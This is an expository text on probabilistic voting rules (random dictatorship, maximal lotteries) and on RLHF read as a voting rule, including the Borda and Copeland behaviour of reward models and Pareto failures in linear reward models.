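Lederer tries to allow more rules by requiring honesty only from voters with certain utilities. One of his rules picks an alternative for certain if all but k voters rank it first, and otherwise draws a ballot at random. In an example with k = 1 and ten residents, eight rank the gallery first, Omar ranks the bathhouse first, and Ruth ranks the clinic first, the gallery second and the bathhouse last. If Ruth is honest, the gallery has an 80% chance and the others 10% each. If she claims to like the gallery best, it wins for certain. She then gives up a 10% chance of her favourite to avoid a 10%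 chance of her least favourite, which benefits her only if the gallery is closer in utility to the clinic than to the bathhouse.

The rule is therefore strategy-proof for voters who like their favourite much more than anything else. Lederer also proves that if some voters may be almost indifferent between their top two alternatives, no strategy-proof rule that excludes unanimously rejected alternatives can be much more decisive than random dictatorship.

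### Two standards of efficiency

A lottery is ex post efficient if it gives no chance to any alternative when everyone prefers some other alternative to it. If a town uses such a lottery to choose a building, there is no other building that everyone prefers to the one drawn. But everyone may still prefer a different lottery.

Economists use first-order stochastic dominance to compare lotteries without knowing people's utilities. Suppose Ruth ranks the buildings ABC. Lottery p dominates lottery q for her if p gives at least as high a chance of A, and at least as high a chance of getting A or B, with at least one of these chances strictly higher. Her expected utility is then higher under p for any utilities that fit her ranking. A lottery is SD-efficient if no other lottery is at least as good for everyone in this sense and better for someone. SD-efficiency implies ex post efficiency, because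 moving probability from one alternative to another that everyone prefers improves the lottery for everyone.

Random dictatorship is SD-efficient if nobody's ranking has ties. It gives each building a chance equal to the share of voters who rank it first. Any lottery that is at least as good for everyone in the SD sense must give each voter's favourite at least the same chance. Those chances already add up to 1, so the two lotteries must be the same. Ruth and Omar prefer their compromise, getting the clinic for certain, only because of their particular utilities. It isn't an SD-improvement, because it gives each of them a lower chance of their favourite.

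When residents like some buildings equally, the town can use random serial dictatorship. The town draws all the residents in a random order, and each in turn strikes out every remaining building except those they like best, until one is left or everyone has had a turn. The result is always ex post efficient, but Anna Bogomolnaia and Hervé Moulin found in 2001 that the lottery may not be SD-efficient. They were studying how to assign objects, such as rooms, to people, where ties are unavoidable because people who care only about their own room are indifferent to how the others are shared out. Bogomolnaia and Moulin also proved that no method of assigning objects by lottery is SD-efficient and strategy-proof in Gibbard's sense while treating people with the same preferences equally.

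*Proving the Incompatibility of Efficiency and Strategyproofness via SMT Solving* (Brandl, Brandt and colleagues, 2016) gives an example with four voters. We can call them Ruth, Omar, Lena and Ivo, and have them choose among the three buildings and a dance hall (D).

| Resident | Best | Middle | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ruth | A and C | | B and D |
| Omar | B and D | | A and C |
| Lena | A and D | B | C |
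| Ivo | B and C | A | D |

Of the 24 possible orders, seven lead to A, seven to B, five to C and five to D. A coin toss between A and B would be better. It would still give all four residents a 50% chance of a favourite, but it would remove the 5/24 chance that Lena and Ivo each now have of getting their worst building.

Brandl and his co-authors used a weaker form of strategy-proofness than Gibbard's. They count a lie as successful only if it raises the voter's expected utility for every set of utilities that fits the true ranking, whereas Gibbard requires only one such set. They proved that even with this weaker condition, no rule that treats all voters alike and all alternatives alike is both SD-efficient and strategy-proof when there are at least four voters and four alternatives and ties are allowed.

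They found the proof with a computer. If a suitable rule existed for more voters and alternatives, one would also exist for four of each, so they only had to rule out that case. The unknowns are the probabilities of the four alternatives in each profile, and the axioms become inequalities linked by "and" and "or". Using an SMT solver, a program that combines logical search with arithmetic, they showed that no probabilities satisfy all the inequalities. They then extracted 94 constraints on 47 profiles that contradict one another, and checked the resulting proof in Isabelle.

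The theorem holds only if voters may rank alternatives as tied, since random dictatorship meets every requirement when they may not. Even with ties, random serial dictatorship meets every requirement when there are at most three alternatives. The team did not determine whether the impossibility also holds for rules that don't treat all alternatives alike.

### Maximal lotteries

Random dictatorship uses only first choices, while a maximal lottery depends on all the majority comparisons. Kreweras described a version in 1965, and Peter Fishburn studied the idea in detail in 1984.

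Let m(x, y) be the number of voters who prefer x to y minus the number who prefer y to x. If we draw x from lottery p and y from lottery q, the expected majority margin of p over q is the sum of p(x) · q(y) · m(x, y) over all pairs. A lottery p is maximal if this expected margin is at least zero for every q. We can picture this as a game in which two players each name a building and the loser pays the winner the majority margin. In a Condorcet cycle, a player who always names the same building will lose to an opponent who notices, so both do best to randomise. By John von Neumann's minimax theorem, a maximal lottery always exists.

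Suppose four voters rank the buildings ABC, three rank them BCA and two rank them CAB. A beats B by 6–3, B beats C by 7–2 and C beats A by 5–4, so the margins are 3, 5 and 1. If the lottery gives A, B and C the probabilities a, b and c, it must not lose on average to any building:

- against A: c − 3b ≥ 0
- against B: 3a − 5c ≥ 0
- against C: 5b − a ≥ 0

So c ≥ 3b and a ≥ 5c/3, which means a ≥ 5b. Since a is also at most 5b, a = 5b and c = 3b. The probabilities add up to 1, so a = 5/9, b = 1/9 and c = 3/9. In a cycle of three, each building's probability is proportional to the margin between the other two.

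| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random dictatorship | 4/9 | 3/9 | 2/9 |
| Maximal lottery | 5/9 | 1/9 | 3/9 |

B has more first-place rankings than C but a much smaller chance of winning under the maximal lottery. If there is a Condorcet winner, it wins with probability 1.

Maximal lotteries are SD-efficient, even with ties, so they cannot also be strategy-proof. In this example, one of the three voters with the ranking BCA can submit CBA instead. B's margin over C falls from 5 to 3, and the lottery now gives A, B and C probabilities of 3/7, 1/7 and 3/7. The voter's chance of getting B rises from 11% to 14%, and the chance of getting B or C rises from 44% to 57%, so the voter benefits from the lie whatever their utilities are. Under random dictatorship, the same lie would lower the chance of B from 3/9 to 2/9.

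If there is a Condorcet winner, no single voter can gain in this way, but a voter with suitable utilities may still want to create a cycle. Lederer proves that with four or more alternatives, no rule that always elects a Condorcet winner is strategy-proof, even if each ranking allows only one set of utilities, as long as those sets meet a mild symmetry condition. With three alternatives, such a rule exists if everyone's utility for their middle choice is exactly halfway between those for their best and worst. *Weak Strategyproofness in Randomized Social Choice* (2024) uses the more lenient definition of honesty and finds rules for strict rankings that elect Condorcet winners and come close to ex post efficiency. It conjectures that no such rule is fully ex post efficient.

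### Why these lotteries?

The main argument for maximal lotteries is an axiomatic one from Brandl, Brandt and Seedig (2015), in *Consistent Probabilistic Social Choice*. They use two conditions:

- Population-consistency: if two groups would each choose a certain lottery, they also choose it when they vote together.
- Composition-consistency: if some alternatives are near-copies that every voter ranks next to one another, the number of copies does not affect the chances of the other alternatives, and the copies share their combined chance as they would if they were the only alternatives.

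Under some mild assumptions, no rule that selects alternatives without assigning them probabilities can meet both conditions. Among lottery rules, only maximal lotteries meet both.

In the earlier example of the town choosing between a gallery (A), a bathhouse (B) and a second, slightly worse bathhouse (C), three residents rank the buildings ABC and two rank them BCA. Under the Borda count, adding C makes B overtake the gallery. The maximal lottery gives the gallery a probability of 1 with or without C, because the gallery beats each bathhouse by 3–2. Random dictatorship also leaves the gallery's chance unchanged when C is added, but it can divide the remaining probability oddly between the bathhouses. If three residents rank the buildings ACB and three rank them BCA, opinion is evenly split between the two bathhouses, yet B gets a 50% chance and C gets none.

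The result also bears on the dispute between Borda and Condorcet. Population-consistency is characteristic of Borda's method and its relatives. Young and Levenglick showed in 1978 that no rule without lotteries can both satisfy it and always elect a Condorcet winner when one exists, but maximal lotteries have both properties.

The original theorem describes electorates only by the share of voters with each ranking. In *Consistent Probabilistic Social Choice Revisited*, Brandl and Brandt (2026) extended it to any finite number of voters. An odd number ensures that only one lottery is maximal. They also found that the theorem holds only if the supply of possible alternatives is unlimited. If the supply is finite, other rules can meet both conditions, though they choose only lotteries that are at least approximately maximal.

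Another argument concerns how much worse a choice can be than the best one. Suppose the sites for A and B are two kilometres apart. Omar lives next to B, while Ruth lives halfway between them and votes for A. If the town builds A, they travel three kilometres in total, compared with one kilometre for B. The votes would be the same if Ruth lived next to A and Omar lived halfway. So whichever building a rule picks from this tied vote, the total distance may be three times the minimum. A coin toss reduces the expected ratio to two. According to *Stable Voting Rules on the Edge of Optimal Metric Distortion* (2026), every earlier rule that guarantees a ratio below three mixes a maximal lottery, or something close to one, with another rule.

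Maximal lotteries also behave oddly, in that adding an alternative can raise the chance that an existing one wins. *Distortion in Online Voting* (2026) illustrates this with the simplest Condorcet cycle, in which Ruth, Omar and Lena rank the buildings ABC, BCA and CAB. Without the clinic on the list, the gallery beats the bathhouse 2–1 and wins for certain. Adding the clinic raises the bathhouse's chance from zero to a third. This cannot happen under random dictatorship, where a new alternative can only take first places away from the others.

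### Arrow's conditions for lotteries

Brandl and Brandt (2017), in *Arrovian Aggregation of Convex Preferences*, proved that comparing lotteries by their expected majority margins gives a collective preference that meets Arrow's Pareto condition and independence and treats everyone equally. This preference is not transitive, since majorities can still cycle. In earlier attempts to weaken transitivity, a cycle could leave society with no best alternative. When lotteries are allowed, some lottery is always at least as good as every other, so the town can choose without a transitive ranking.

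In this theory, Ruth prefers lottery p to lottery q if a draw from p is more likely to give her the better building than an independent draw from q. Brandl and Brandt show that, if people may rank the alternatives in any way and some mild conditions hold, this is the only kind of preference over lotteries that allows an anonymous rule to meet Arrow's conditions. That rule is unique, and the lotteries it ranks highest are the maximal lotteries.

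This way of comparing lotteries can make even one person's preferences cyclic. Suppose Ruth ranks the buildings ABCD and considers these three options:

- p: a 40% chance of A and a 60% chance of D
- q: a 60% chance of B and a 40% chance of D
- r: C for certain

She prefers p to q, because p gives the better building 40% of the time and q only 36%. She prefers q to r by 60% to 40%, and r to p by the same margin. Brandl and Brandt argue that this cycle is not a problem, because someone free to choose any mixture of the three can pick the best one and has no reason to keep switching. They also cite experiments in which people violate expected utility theory.

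More seriously, the strength of a preference no longer matters. If Ruth ranks the buildings A, B, C, she must prefer a 51% chance of A and a 49% chance of C to having B for certain, even if she only slightly prefers A to B and thinks C would be a disaster. If people maximise expected utility instead, an anonymous rule can meet Arrow's conditions only when each person divides the alternatives into two classes, such as acceptable and unacceptable. The rule is then approval voting, which ranks alternatives by how many people accept them.

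### Objections to leaving it to chance

Brandl, Brandt and Seedig accept that choosing a president by lottery would be highly controversial and that many would see it as a failure of deliberative democracy. Lederer finds chance especially undesirable when the ballots show a clear winner, because the result then depends on luck instead of on what voters want.

This counts more heavily against random dictatorship, which involves chance as soon as two voters have different favourites. A maximal lottery involves no chance when there is a Condorcet winner. Brandl and colleagues report simulations with 15 voters, using a model common in political science, in which a Condorcet winner existed 98% of the time with three alternatives and 59% with fifty. Even without a Condorcet winner, the lottery usually involves few alternatives, on average fewer than four when there are as many as thirty to choose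 from.

Some ties, too, can be broken fairly only by chance. When Ruth, Omar and Lena rank the buildings ABC, BCA and CAB, a rule that picks a building without using chance must favour some resident or some building. Felsenthal and Machover, who rediscovered maximal lotteries in 1992, thought nothing could be fairer than such a lottery, but that societies might differ in whether they accept it. Athenians, for example, chose many of their officials by lot. Felsenthal and Machover wanted to consult the public before anyone used the method in elections.

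People may also dislike the risk. A town builds its clinic once, so residents who lose the draw will not get another. Brandl and his co-authors therefore recommend lotteries mainly for decisions that recur, such as where a group of colleagues has lunch or which song an internet radio station plays next. Over many draws, each alternative is chosen roughly in proportion to its probability.

The probabilities can also serve as shares of something divisible, without any randomness. In an example by Brandl and Brandt, 100 delegates choose among four proposals for dividing a national budget, and their majority preferences form a cycle. The maximal lottery gives weights of 1/6, 1/6 and 2/3 to three of the proposals and none to the fourth. Averaging the proposals with these weights gives 25% of the budget to education, 26.7% to transport, 30% to health and 18.3% to the military. But the method doesn't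 account for diminishing returns, or for one department's spending making another's more useful. Because of these effects, a compromise on a real budget may be worth much more or much less than the average value of the proposals it combines.

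## Human feedback treated as voting, from 2020 on

Since about 2020, companies that build AI systems have faced a version of the town's problem. A language model is a program that writes a response to a prompt, such as a question. It first learns from a huge amount of text, which teaches it to continue a text plausibly but not to give helpful answers or avoid harmful ones. Companies therefore train it further on people's judgements of its responses, and people often disagree about which response is better.

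The standard method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* (Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues, 2024) called it the primary strategy at OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google.

### From comparisons to a trained model

Suppose a user asks for a joke about politicians, and the model can write a sharp joke (A), a mild joke (B) or a polite refusal (C). Training has three stages, which *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) describes in detail.

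1. **Comparisons.** People called annotators each see two responses to the same prompt and pick the better one.
2. **Reward model.** A second program, the reward model, learns to give each response y a numerical score s(y). It assumes that an annotator prefers x to y with probability σ(s(x) − s(y)), where σ(t) = 1/(1 + e^(−t)). Equal scores mean a probability of 50%, a lead of 1 means 73%, and a lead of 3 means 95%. For each comparison, the Bradley–Terry loss is −log σ(s(winner) − s(loser)), which is small if the winner's score is much higher. Training looks for the scores with the lowest total loss.
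3. **Policy.** The language model is now treated as a policy, a probability distribution over responses to each prompt. Training raises its average score but subtracts a penalty for moving away from the base model, which is the language model as it was before this stage.

If the third stage works perfectly, the probability of each response is proportional to

(probability under the base model) × exp(β · s(y)),

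where β is larger the weaker the penalty.

### Who votes, and on what?

The annotators are the voters, the responses are the alternatives, and the order of the scores is the collective ranking. This matches Arrow's setting only loosely.

| | Arrow | Human feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Voters | Everyone in society | A sample of annotators |
| Alternatives | A fixed list | An unlimited number of possible responses |
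| Ballots | A full ranking from each voter | A few comparisons from each annotator |
| Result | A ranking of the listed alternatives | Scores for all responses, including ones nobody has compared |

The reward model has to generalise to new responses, to new prompts and to people outside the sample. The choice of alternatives is also open. Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang (2025), in *Clone-Robust AI Alignment*, point out that an alternative could be a single answer, a question paired with an answer, or the language model that wrote the answer. According to *Mapping Social Choice Theory to RLHF* (2024), such differences affect how the well-known theorems of social choice carry over. It is therefore easiest to start with an idealised case that removes most of these differences.

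### Why the scores follow the Borda count

Suppose there is one prompt, unlimited data, and a reward model that can give each response any score at all. Let P(y, z) be the share of annotators who prefer y to z, and let D(z) be the share of z among the responses that annotators see. A response counts as winning half the time against itself. The Borda score of y is then its average win rate,

Borda(y) = Σ D(z) · P(y, z),

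with the sum running over all responses z. If all responses appear equally often, this ranks them exactly as the ordinary Borda count does.

The proof that the fitted scores give the same ranking is short.

1. Raise s(y) slightly. The total loss changes at a rate proportional to Σ D(z) · [σ(s(y) − s(z)) − P(y, z)], the gap between the win rate that the scores predict for y and its actual win rate.
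2. At the lowest possible loss this rate is zero for every response, so Borda(y) = Σ D(z) · σ(s(y) − s(z)).
3. Define f(t) = Σ D(z) · σ(t − s(z)). This function is the same for every response, and it always rises with t. Since Borda(y) = f(s(y)), a response has a higher fitted score exactly when it has a higher Borda score.

Halpern and colleagues trace the equation in step 2 to the mathematician Ernst Zermelo in 1929. Anand Siththaranjan and colleagues restated the result for human feedback in 2023. Training commonly also penalises large scores, and Procaccia and colleagues show that this doesn't change the ranking.

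The fitted scores satisfy the Pareto condition. If every annotator ranks x above y, anyone who prefers y to some third response also prefers x to that response. So x does at least as well as y against every other response, and it wins every direct comparison with y. It therefore has a higher Borda score and a higher fitted score than y.

The five-voter profile from Arrow's conditions shows that independence fails. Suppose three annotators rank the responses ABC, two rank them BCA, and each response appears equally often. With C's score set to 0, the fit gives A about 1.24 and B about 1.55, so B ranks above A even though three of the five annotators prefer A to B.

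| Comparison | Annotators who prefer the first | Probability from the fitted scores |
|---|---|---|
| A over B | 60% | 42% |
| A over C | 60% | 78% |
| B over C | 100% | 82% |

The fitted win rates are wrong for every pair, but their totals are correct. A's two win rates add up to 120% in both columns, and B's add up to 140%. The mild joke (B) therefore ranks first, although the sharp joke (A) is the Condorcet winner. As in the earlier election, A would take the lead if the two annotators who ranked the responses BCA moved C to last place.

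Policy training can magnify a small lead. If the base model gives the three responses equal probability, with β = 1 the trained model outputs the mild joke 51% of the time and the sharp one 38% of the time. With β = 10, it outputs the mild joke about 95% of the time.

*Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (2025) uses the same profile, with colours in place of responses, and calls the result counterintuitive because three of the five people rank the losing colour first. One argument for the mild joke is that no annotator ranks it last, while two rank the sharp joke last. Halpern and colleagues describe this as the Borda count's tendency to favour broadly acceptable responses, and note the usual complaint that it favours bland responses over distinctive ones.

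The scores don't measure how strongly annotators feel, although they look like utilities. If all annotators value B at 0.69 more than A on the Bradley–Terry scale, they will pick A a third of the time. Suppose that in another group, half value B at 6.9 more than A and the other half value B at 0.69 less than A. This group will also pick A a third of the time, although B's average lead is 3.1. Procaccia and colleagues use populations like these to prove that no method can reliably recover average values from such comparisons, however many it has.

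### A different rule from the same annotators

Many companies replace the annotators' separate answers on each pair with the majority's answer before fitting the scores. Halpern and colleagues explain that this changes the voting rule to Copeland's, which ranks responses by how many others they beat in a majority vote. The sharp joke beats both other responses, the mild joke beats one and the refusal beats none, so the ranking is ABC.

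Copeland's rule always puts a Condorcet winner first, but it treats a 51% majority the same as a unanimous one. In a Condorcet cycle of three responses, each beats one other, so all three tie. The rule respects unanimity and treats all annotators alike, so by Arrow's theorem it too must violate independence. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (2026) cites a related result, that RLHF selects Condorcet winners if a single evaluator labels each comparison. The way labels are handled can therefore decide which response wins.

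### Near-duplicate responses

The list of candidates in an election is usually settled before anyone votes, but in RLHF a language model writes the alternatives, and it may write some of them many times in slightly different words. This makes the loss of independence a more serious problem in RLHF.

In the joke example, let c be the share of refusals among the responses that annotators see. The Borda score of the sharp joke minus that of the mild joke is 0.1 − 0.5c, so the sharp joke wins if refusals make up less than a fifth of the responses, and the mild joke wins if they make up more. The winner can therefore change with how often the model refuses, even though the annotators' opinions stay the same.

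Procaccia and colleagues prove the general point with three responses, X, Y and Z. Forty percent of the annotators rank them XYZ, 30% ZXY and 30% YZX, and annotators sometimes choose the response they like less. X has the highest total win rate, 1.59 to Y's 1.50. Adding an exact copy of Z puts Y ahead, 2.14 to 2.04, because Y beats Z 64% of the time and X beats Z only 45%.

They also ran an experiment with the prompt "Describe Paris". The language model GPT-4o-mini wrote the descriptions and simulated three types of annotator, who cared to different degrees about food, art and romance. A reward model trained on the original data gave descriptions of romance the highest average score. After the researchers added near-duplicates, descriptions of art scored highest. They designed the experiment to show that the problem can occur and drew no conclusion about how often it occurs in practice.

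To limit the effect of near-duplicates, Procaccia and colleagues give less weight to responses that resemble others. They represent each response as a point in space and weight it by the share of the space that lies closer to it than to any other response. Suppose three responses lie at corners of a square, and one has a weight of 0.375. If a near-duplicate is added beside it, the original's weight falls to 0.025 and the duplicate gets 0.395, while the other two weights change little. Together, the pair has only slightly more weight than the original had alone. Procaccia and colleagues prove that near-duplicates then barely affect the scores if annotators feel similarly about responses that lie close together.

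If a claim and its denial lie close together because they share most of their words, the method treats them as near-duplicates even though people judge them very differently. Halpern and colleagues note that the designer must now specify when two responses count as close, instead of finding the duplicates. The proof also assumes many comparisons for every pair of responses, but in practice a response may appear in only one comparison.

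### Does Arrow's theorem rule out democratic alignment?

Mishra (2023), in *AI Alignment and Social Choice*, draws much stronger conclusions from the theorems. AI alignment is the problem of making AI systems act as people intend and in line with their values. Mishra argues from Arrow's theorem that no unique voting rule can align a model through RLHF while treating all annotators equally, and concludes from Sen's theorem about rights that aligning a model with everyone at once is impossible.

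The first claim goes beyond what Arrow proved. Many rules, including Borda's and Copeland's, treat all annotators equally. Arrow's theorem implies that each of them must break one of his other conditions, so the question is which condition RLHF breaks and how much that matters.

- **Unrestricted domain.** Annotators can disagree about a political joke in any way, so this condition is reasonable for contentious prompts. It matters less for tasks on which evaluators mostly agree, where RLHF has worked well.
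- **Collective ordering.** A reward model meets this condition automatically, because its scores are numbers. But the final product is a policy, and a policy does not need a ranking behind it.
- **Weak Pareto.** The idealised fit meets this condition. It can fail when scores depend on a limited set of features, as *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* (2024) shows.
- **Independence.** The fit violates this condition.
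- **Non-dictatorship.** The fit meets this condition, because it uses only the share of annotators who prefer each response.

So the idealised form of RLHF already escapes Arrow's theorem by giving up independence. Conitzer and colleagues also recommend relaxing independence. They read the decades of research since Arrow as showing that a rule based on rankings must relax it to avoid dictators, oligarchies and vetoes, and that many usable rules then remain. They would make the choice of rule explicit. Several annotators would rank the same responses, a chosen social welfare function would combine their rankings, and the reward model would learn from the result.

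Conitzer and colleagues have the better of this argument, since a theorem about five conditions cannot exclude rules that meet four. But their answer leaves open which rule to use, and they show how much depends on it. In their example, 23 people rank three alternatives:

| People | Ranking |
|---|---|
| 4 | ABC |
| 4 | ACB |
| 9 | BCA |
| 4 | CAB |
| 2 | CBA |

Each of three voting rules produces a different winner. The Borda count gives the ranking CBA. Instant runoff, which eliminates the alternative with the fewest first-place votes and transfers those votes, gives ABC. Ranked pairs, which here breaks the majority cycle by dropping the narrowest majority, gives BCA.

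This supports Mishra's practical advice, which doesn't depend on the impossibility claim. Mishra wants companies to publish their voting rule along with other information about a model. Otherwise two companies could hire annotators with the same views and still produce models that behave differently, and an outside auditor could not tell why.

### What Sen's theorem adds

Mishra's second argument concerns private preferences, such as a student's wish to avoid language they consider racist. By Sen's theorem, no rule that works for every preference profile and respects unanimity can always protect the private choices of even two people. Mishra infers that any system trained with RLHF "will be misaligned with every user in some dimension".

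The theorem shows only that a conflict arises for some profile, and Mishra's example contains no conflict. Two annotators judge whether a model should call a political party fascist, say that the party is not fascist, or stay neutral. The first ranks these responses "neutral", "fascist", "not fascist". The second ranks them "not fascist", "neutral", "fascist". Mishra lets the second annotator decide two pairs, "neutral" against "fascist" and "not fascist" against "neutral". This produces the second annotator's ranking, which has no cycle and overrides no unanimous preference. The same two rankings do create Sen's paradox if the first annotator decides between "fascist" and "not fascist", and the second between "not fascist" and "neutral". The collective ranking then puts "fascist" above "not fascist" and "not fascist" above "neutral", but both annotators prefer "neutral" to "fascist".

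The analogy is also weak because Sen's theorem concerns rankings of complete states of society, whereas a language model can respond differently to different people. If Ruth doesn't want sharp jokes in her own conversations and Omar does, a model that knows their wishes can satisfy both. A conflict with unanimity arises only if each also cares what the other reads, as Prude and Lewd did.

Mishra's criticism does apply to a single reward model that pools everyone's comparisons and has no information about the user, because Ruth and Omar then get the same mixture of jokes. Mishra proposes building models for particular groups or tasks. Conitzer and colleagues also consider using several AI systems instead of one, but warn that this could divide people unnecessarily and that systems with different goals might come into conflict. Some decisions can't be split, such as which system a national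 government should use for all its citizens.

### Arrow's theorem for sampled voters

A company never sees the full profile of preferences that Arrow's theorem assumes. Qiu (2024), in *Representative Social Choice*, asks whether the impossibility still holds when a rule has only a sample. Each item in the sample is one random person's ranking of the possible outcomes of one random issue. The rule must use these rankings to produce a collective ranking for every issue, including issues absent from the sample. It may also have to choose from a limited set of results, such as those a language model can learn.

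When each issue has only two outcomes, majority voting works well, and with a large enough sample its result is close to the best available for the whole population. A more flexible set of permitted results requires more data, because a flexible rule can fit the quirks of the sample. Halving the error requires roughly four times as much data.

With three or more outcomes, Qiu replaces Arrow's conditions with versions that must hold with a probability that quickly approaches 1 as the sample grows:

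- Pareto: the rule does not reverse a unanimous preference if it could correct the reversal without changing anything else.
- Independence: the collective ranking of two outcomes stays the same if the population's preferences between those two do.
- Convergence: unless the population is evenly split between two outcomes, the rule settles on one order for them.

If every combination of rankings is a permitted result, no rule meets all three conditions. Non-dictatorship is not one of the three because every rule of this kind meets it. The people in the sample are interchangeable, so no rule can single one out.

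Limiting the permitted results does not reliably avoid the impossibility. Qiu calls the order "u above v" privileged on an issue if, whenever a permitted result ranks v above u on that issue, swapping the two gives another permitted result. If the privileged orders on even one issue form a cycle of three or more outcomes, the impossibility returns, under stricter versions of independence and convergence. In Qiu's example, a jury considers acquittal, community service or prison for several defendants. Fairness may require that a small theft never bring a harsher penalty than a large one, which limits the permitted results for the two thieves. But if the jury can rank the penalties in any order for an unrelated fraud case, that case alone is enough to bring back the impossibility.

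Sampling therefore does not avoid Arrow's theorem. Conitzer and colleagues respond to the original theorem by relaxing independence, and that response applies here as well. Qiu's model differs from actual training because each person in it ranks all the outcomes of an issue, whereas an annotator usually compares only two responses.

### Are preferences the right input?

Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, reject the assumption, shared by everyone else in this dispute, that the aim is to combine preferences. Companies usually ask annotators which response better meets a given standard, such as being helpful, harmless or truthful. An annotator who loves sharp jokes may still choose a mild one as less harmful. On this view, the comparisons are evidence about what the standard requires, and it is a mistake to describe RLHF as alignment with human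 preferences.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue that an AI system should instead follow standards that suit its role, such as those of a good assistant, and that everyone with a stake in the system should negotiate and agree on these standards. They expect this to produce many systems with different standards rather than one that serves humanity's combined preferences.

If annotators are judging responses against a standard rather than reporting their own preferences, the Pareto condition means something different. When all annotators choose a mild joke over a sharp one under an instruction to avoid harm, they agree that it is less harmful, not that they want it. A reward model that ranked the sharp joke higher would be wrong about which joke is less harmful but might not go against anyone's wishes. If there is a correct answer about which response is less harmful, annotators who disagree cannot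 all be right, and combining their answers is a way of estimating the truth.

The aggregation problem remains despite this objection. Annotators can interpret "harmful" differently, and the fitted scores then follow the Borda count of their judgements, as they would for preferences. The people who negotiate the standards will also disagree, and if they cannot reach agreement, they will need a rule for deciding.

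### What non-dictatorship leaves unregulated

Non-dictatorship limits power only weakly in Arrow's own setting, and even more weakly when applied to human feedback. Mishra notes that a process in which two annotators held all the power would meet the condition, but nobody would call it democratic. The condition applies only to the people whose preferences enter the rule, so it places no limit on the company that runs the process.

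The company decides whom to ask. Mishra reported in 2023 that about half of OpenAI's annotators were Filipino or Bangladeshi nationals, probably because their labour was cheap, and that the company selected annotators who agreed with its researchers. Conitzer and colleagues suggest drawing a representative sample, as some countries do for citizens' assemblies, or letting the people affected elect representatives. They also question whether annotators should always count equally, since some may have more expertise and others may follow their peers.

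The company also writes the annotators' instructions. If it tells them to put harmlessness before humour, many may switch from the sharp joke to the mild one, and the result will change more than any single annotator could change it. Arrow's conditions do not cover this influence, because his theory takes the rankings as given.

Finally, the company chooses the voting rule, perhaps without noticing. An and Du (2026) observe in *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* that many machine learning systems already contain such rules, often unexamined as ethical choices. An engineer who picks a loss function, or keeps only the majority's answer on each pair, may be choosing between Borda and Copeland. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (2026) proposes that a planner instead start with a goal, such as the greatest total welfare within a chosen limit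 on the harm to any person or group, and then derive the training method from it.

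## Why reward models can overrule unanimous annotators

If a reward model can give each response any score, the fitted scores follow the Borda count and respect every unanimous preference. But in practice, a reward model uses one formula to compute every score from features of the response, so that it can score responses no annotator has seen. Adjusting the formula to correct one score changes others too, so the best fit can rank x below y even though every annotator prefers x. Halpern and colleagues note that every standard voting rule avoids this failure in the classical setting, where the rule can return any ranking.

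### Scores from shared features

Luise Ge and colleagues, in *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback*, study the simplest formula of this kind. Each response y is a list of d numbers, its features, and the reward model has a list of d weights, θ. The score is their inner product:

r(y) = θ₁y₁ + θ₂y₂ + … + θ_d y_d.

One way to build such a model is to remove the last layer of a language model, use the numbers that the remaining layers produce as features, and train only the weights on those features. Ge and colleagues assume that each voter also scores responses by an inner product, with personal weights. The rule takes only the voters' rankings as input and must return a ranking that some set of weights can produce. Ge and colleagues call this setting linear social choice.

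A linear reward model may be able to produce only a few of the possible rankings. *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment* (Nasipuri, Chowdhury and Roy, 2026) gives the example of three responses described by a single feature, with values 0, 1 and 2. A positive weight ranks them in one order and a negative weight in the reverse order. No weight produces any of the other four strict rankings.

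This shortage alone does not force the reward model to violate the Pareto condition. Every voter's ranking comes from some set of weights, so the model could use Ruth's weights. It would then respect every unanimous preference, though Ruth would be a dictator. Weights that satisfy the Pareto condition therefore always exist in this setting, but training may not produce them.

Training chooses the weights with the lowest total loss. Each time a voter prefers x to y, the model incurs a loss of ℓ(r(y) − r(x)). For the Bradley–Terry loss, ℓ(t) = log(1 + eᵗ). Ge and colleagues prove that the resulting rule violates the Pareto condition for some profile whenever

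- ℓ takes some value below ℓ(0), and
- ℓ is either convex and never decreasing, or strictly convex.

This covers the Bradley–Terry loss and most of its common substitutes. These rules also violate pairwise majority consistency, which requires a rule to return the majority ranking whenever that ranking has no cycles or ties and some weights can produce it. More data would not help, because the theorem already assumes that the rule has every voter's complete ranking.

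### Six responses and three annotators

The proof starts with three responses, a = (2, 1), b = (1, 1) and c = (0, 0), and adds a near-copy of each: a′ = (2 − ε, 1), b′ = (1 − ε, 1) and c′ = (−ε, δε), where ε is a small positive number and δ lies between 0 and 1. A majority of voters rank the responses a, a′, b, b′, c′, c. The rest rank them c′, c, b′, b, a′, a. Both groups prefer c′ to c, but they disagree about every other pair.

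Suppose the first feature measures how funny a response is and the second how polite it is. Ruth and Omar like both qualities, with weights of 1 and 3. Lena dislikes humour and doesn't care about politeness, so her weights are −1 and 0. With ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.5, the Bradley–Terry fit gives weights of about 0.42 and 0.09.

| Response | Features | Ruth's and Omar's score | Lena's score | Fitted score |
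|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | (2, 1) | 5 | −2 | 0.93 |
| a′ | (1.9, 1) | 4.9 | −1.9 | 0.89 |
| b | (1, 1) | 4 | −1 | 0.51 |
| b′ | (0.9, 1) | 3.9 | −0.9 | 0.47 |
| c′ | (−0.1, 0.05) | 0.05 | 0.1 | −0.04 |
| c | (0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The reward model ranks c above c′, although all three annotators prefer c′. Lena prefers c′ because it is less funny, while Ruth and Omar prefer it because it is more polite. The fitted weight on humour is positive, in line with the majority's preference, and the weight on politeness is close to zero, so c′ loses points for being less funny and gains hardly any for being more polite.

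The case ε = 0, where each copy coincides with its original, shows why politeness gets so little weight. Two of the three annotators prefer a to b, and the same two prefer b to c. The best scores for a, b and c are evenly spaced, at about 0.94, 0.47 and 0. Weights of 0.47 for humour and 0 for politeness produce exactly these scores. Moving the copies slightly away from their originals changes the best weights only slightly, so for small ε the model still scores c above c′. Other loss functions may give politeness some weight, but c′ still scores below c if δ is small enough.

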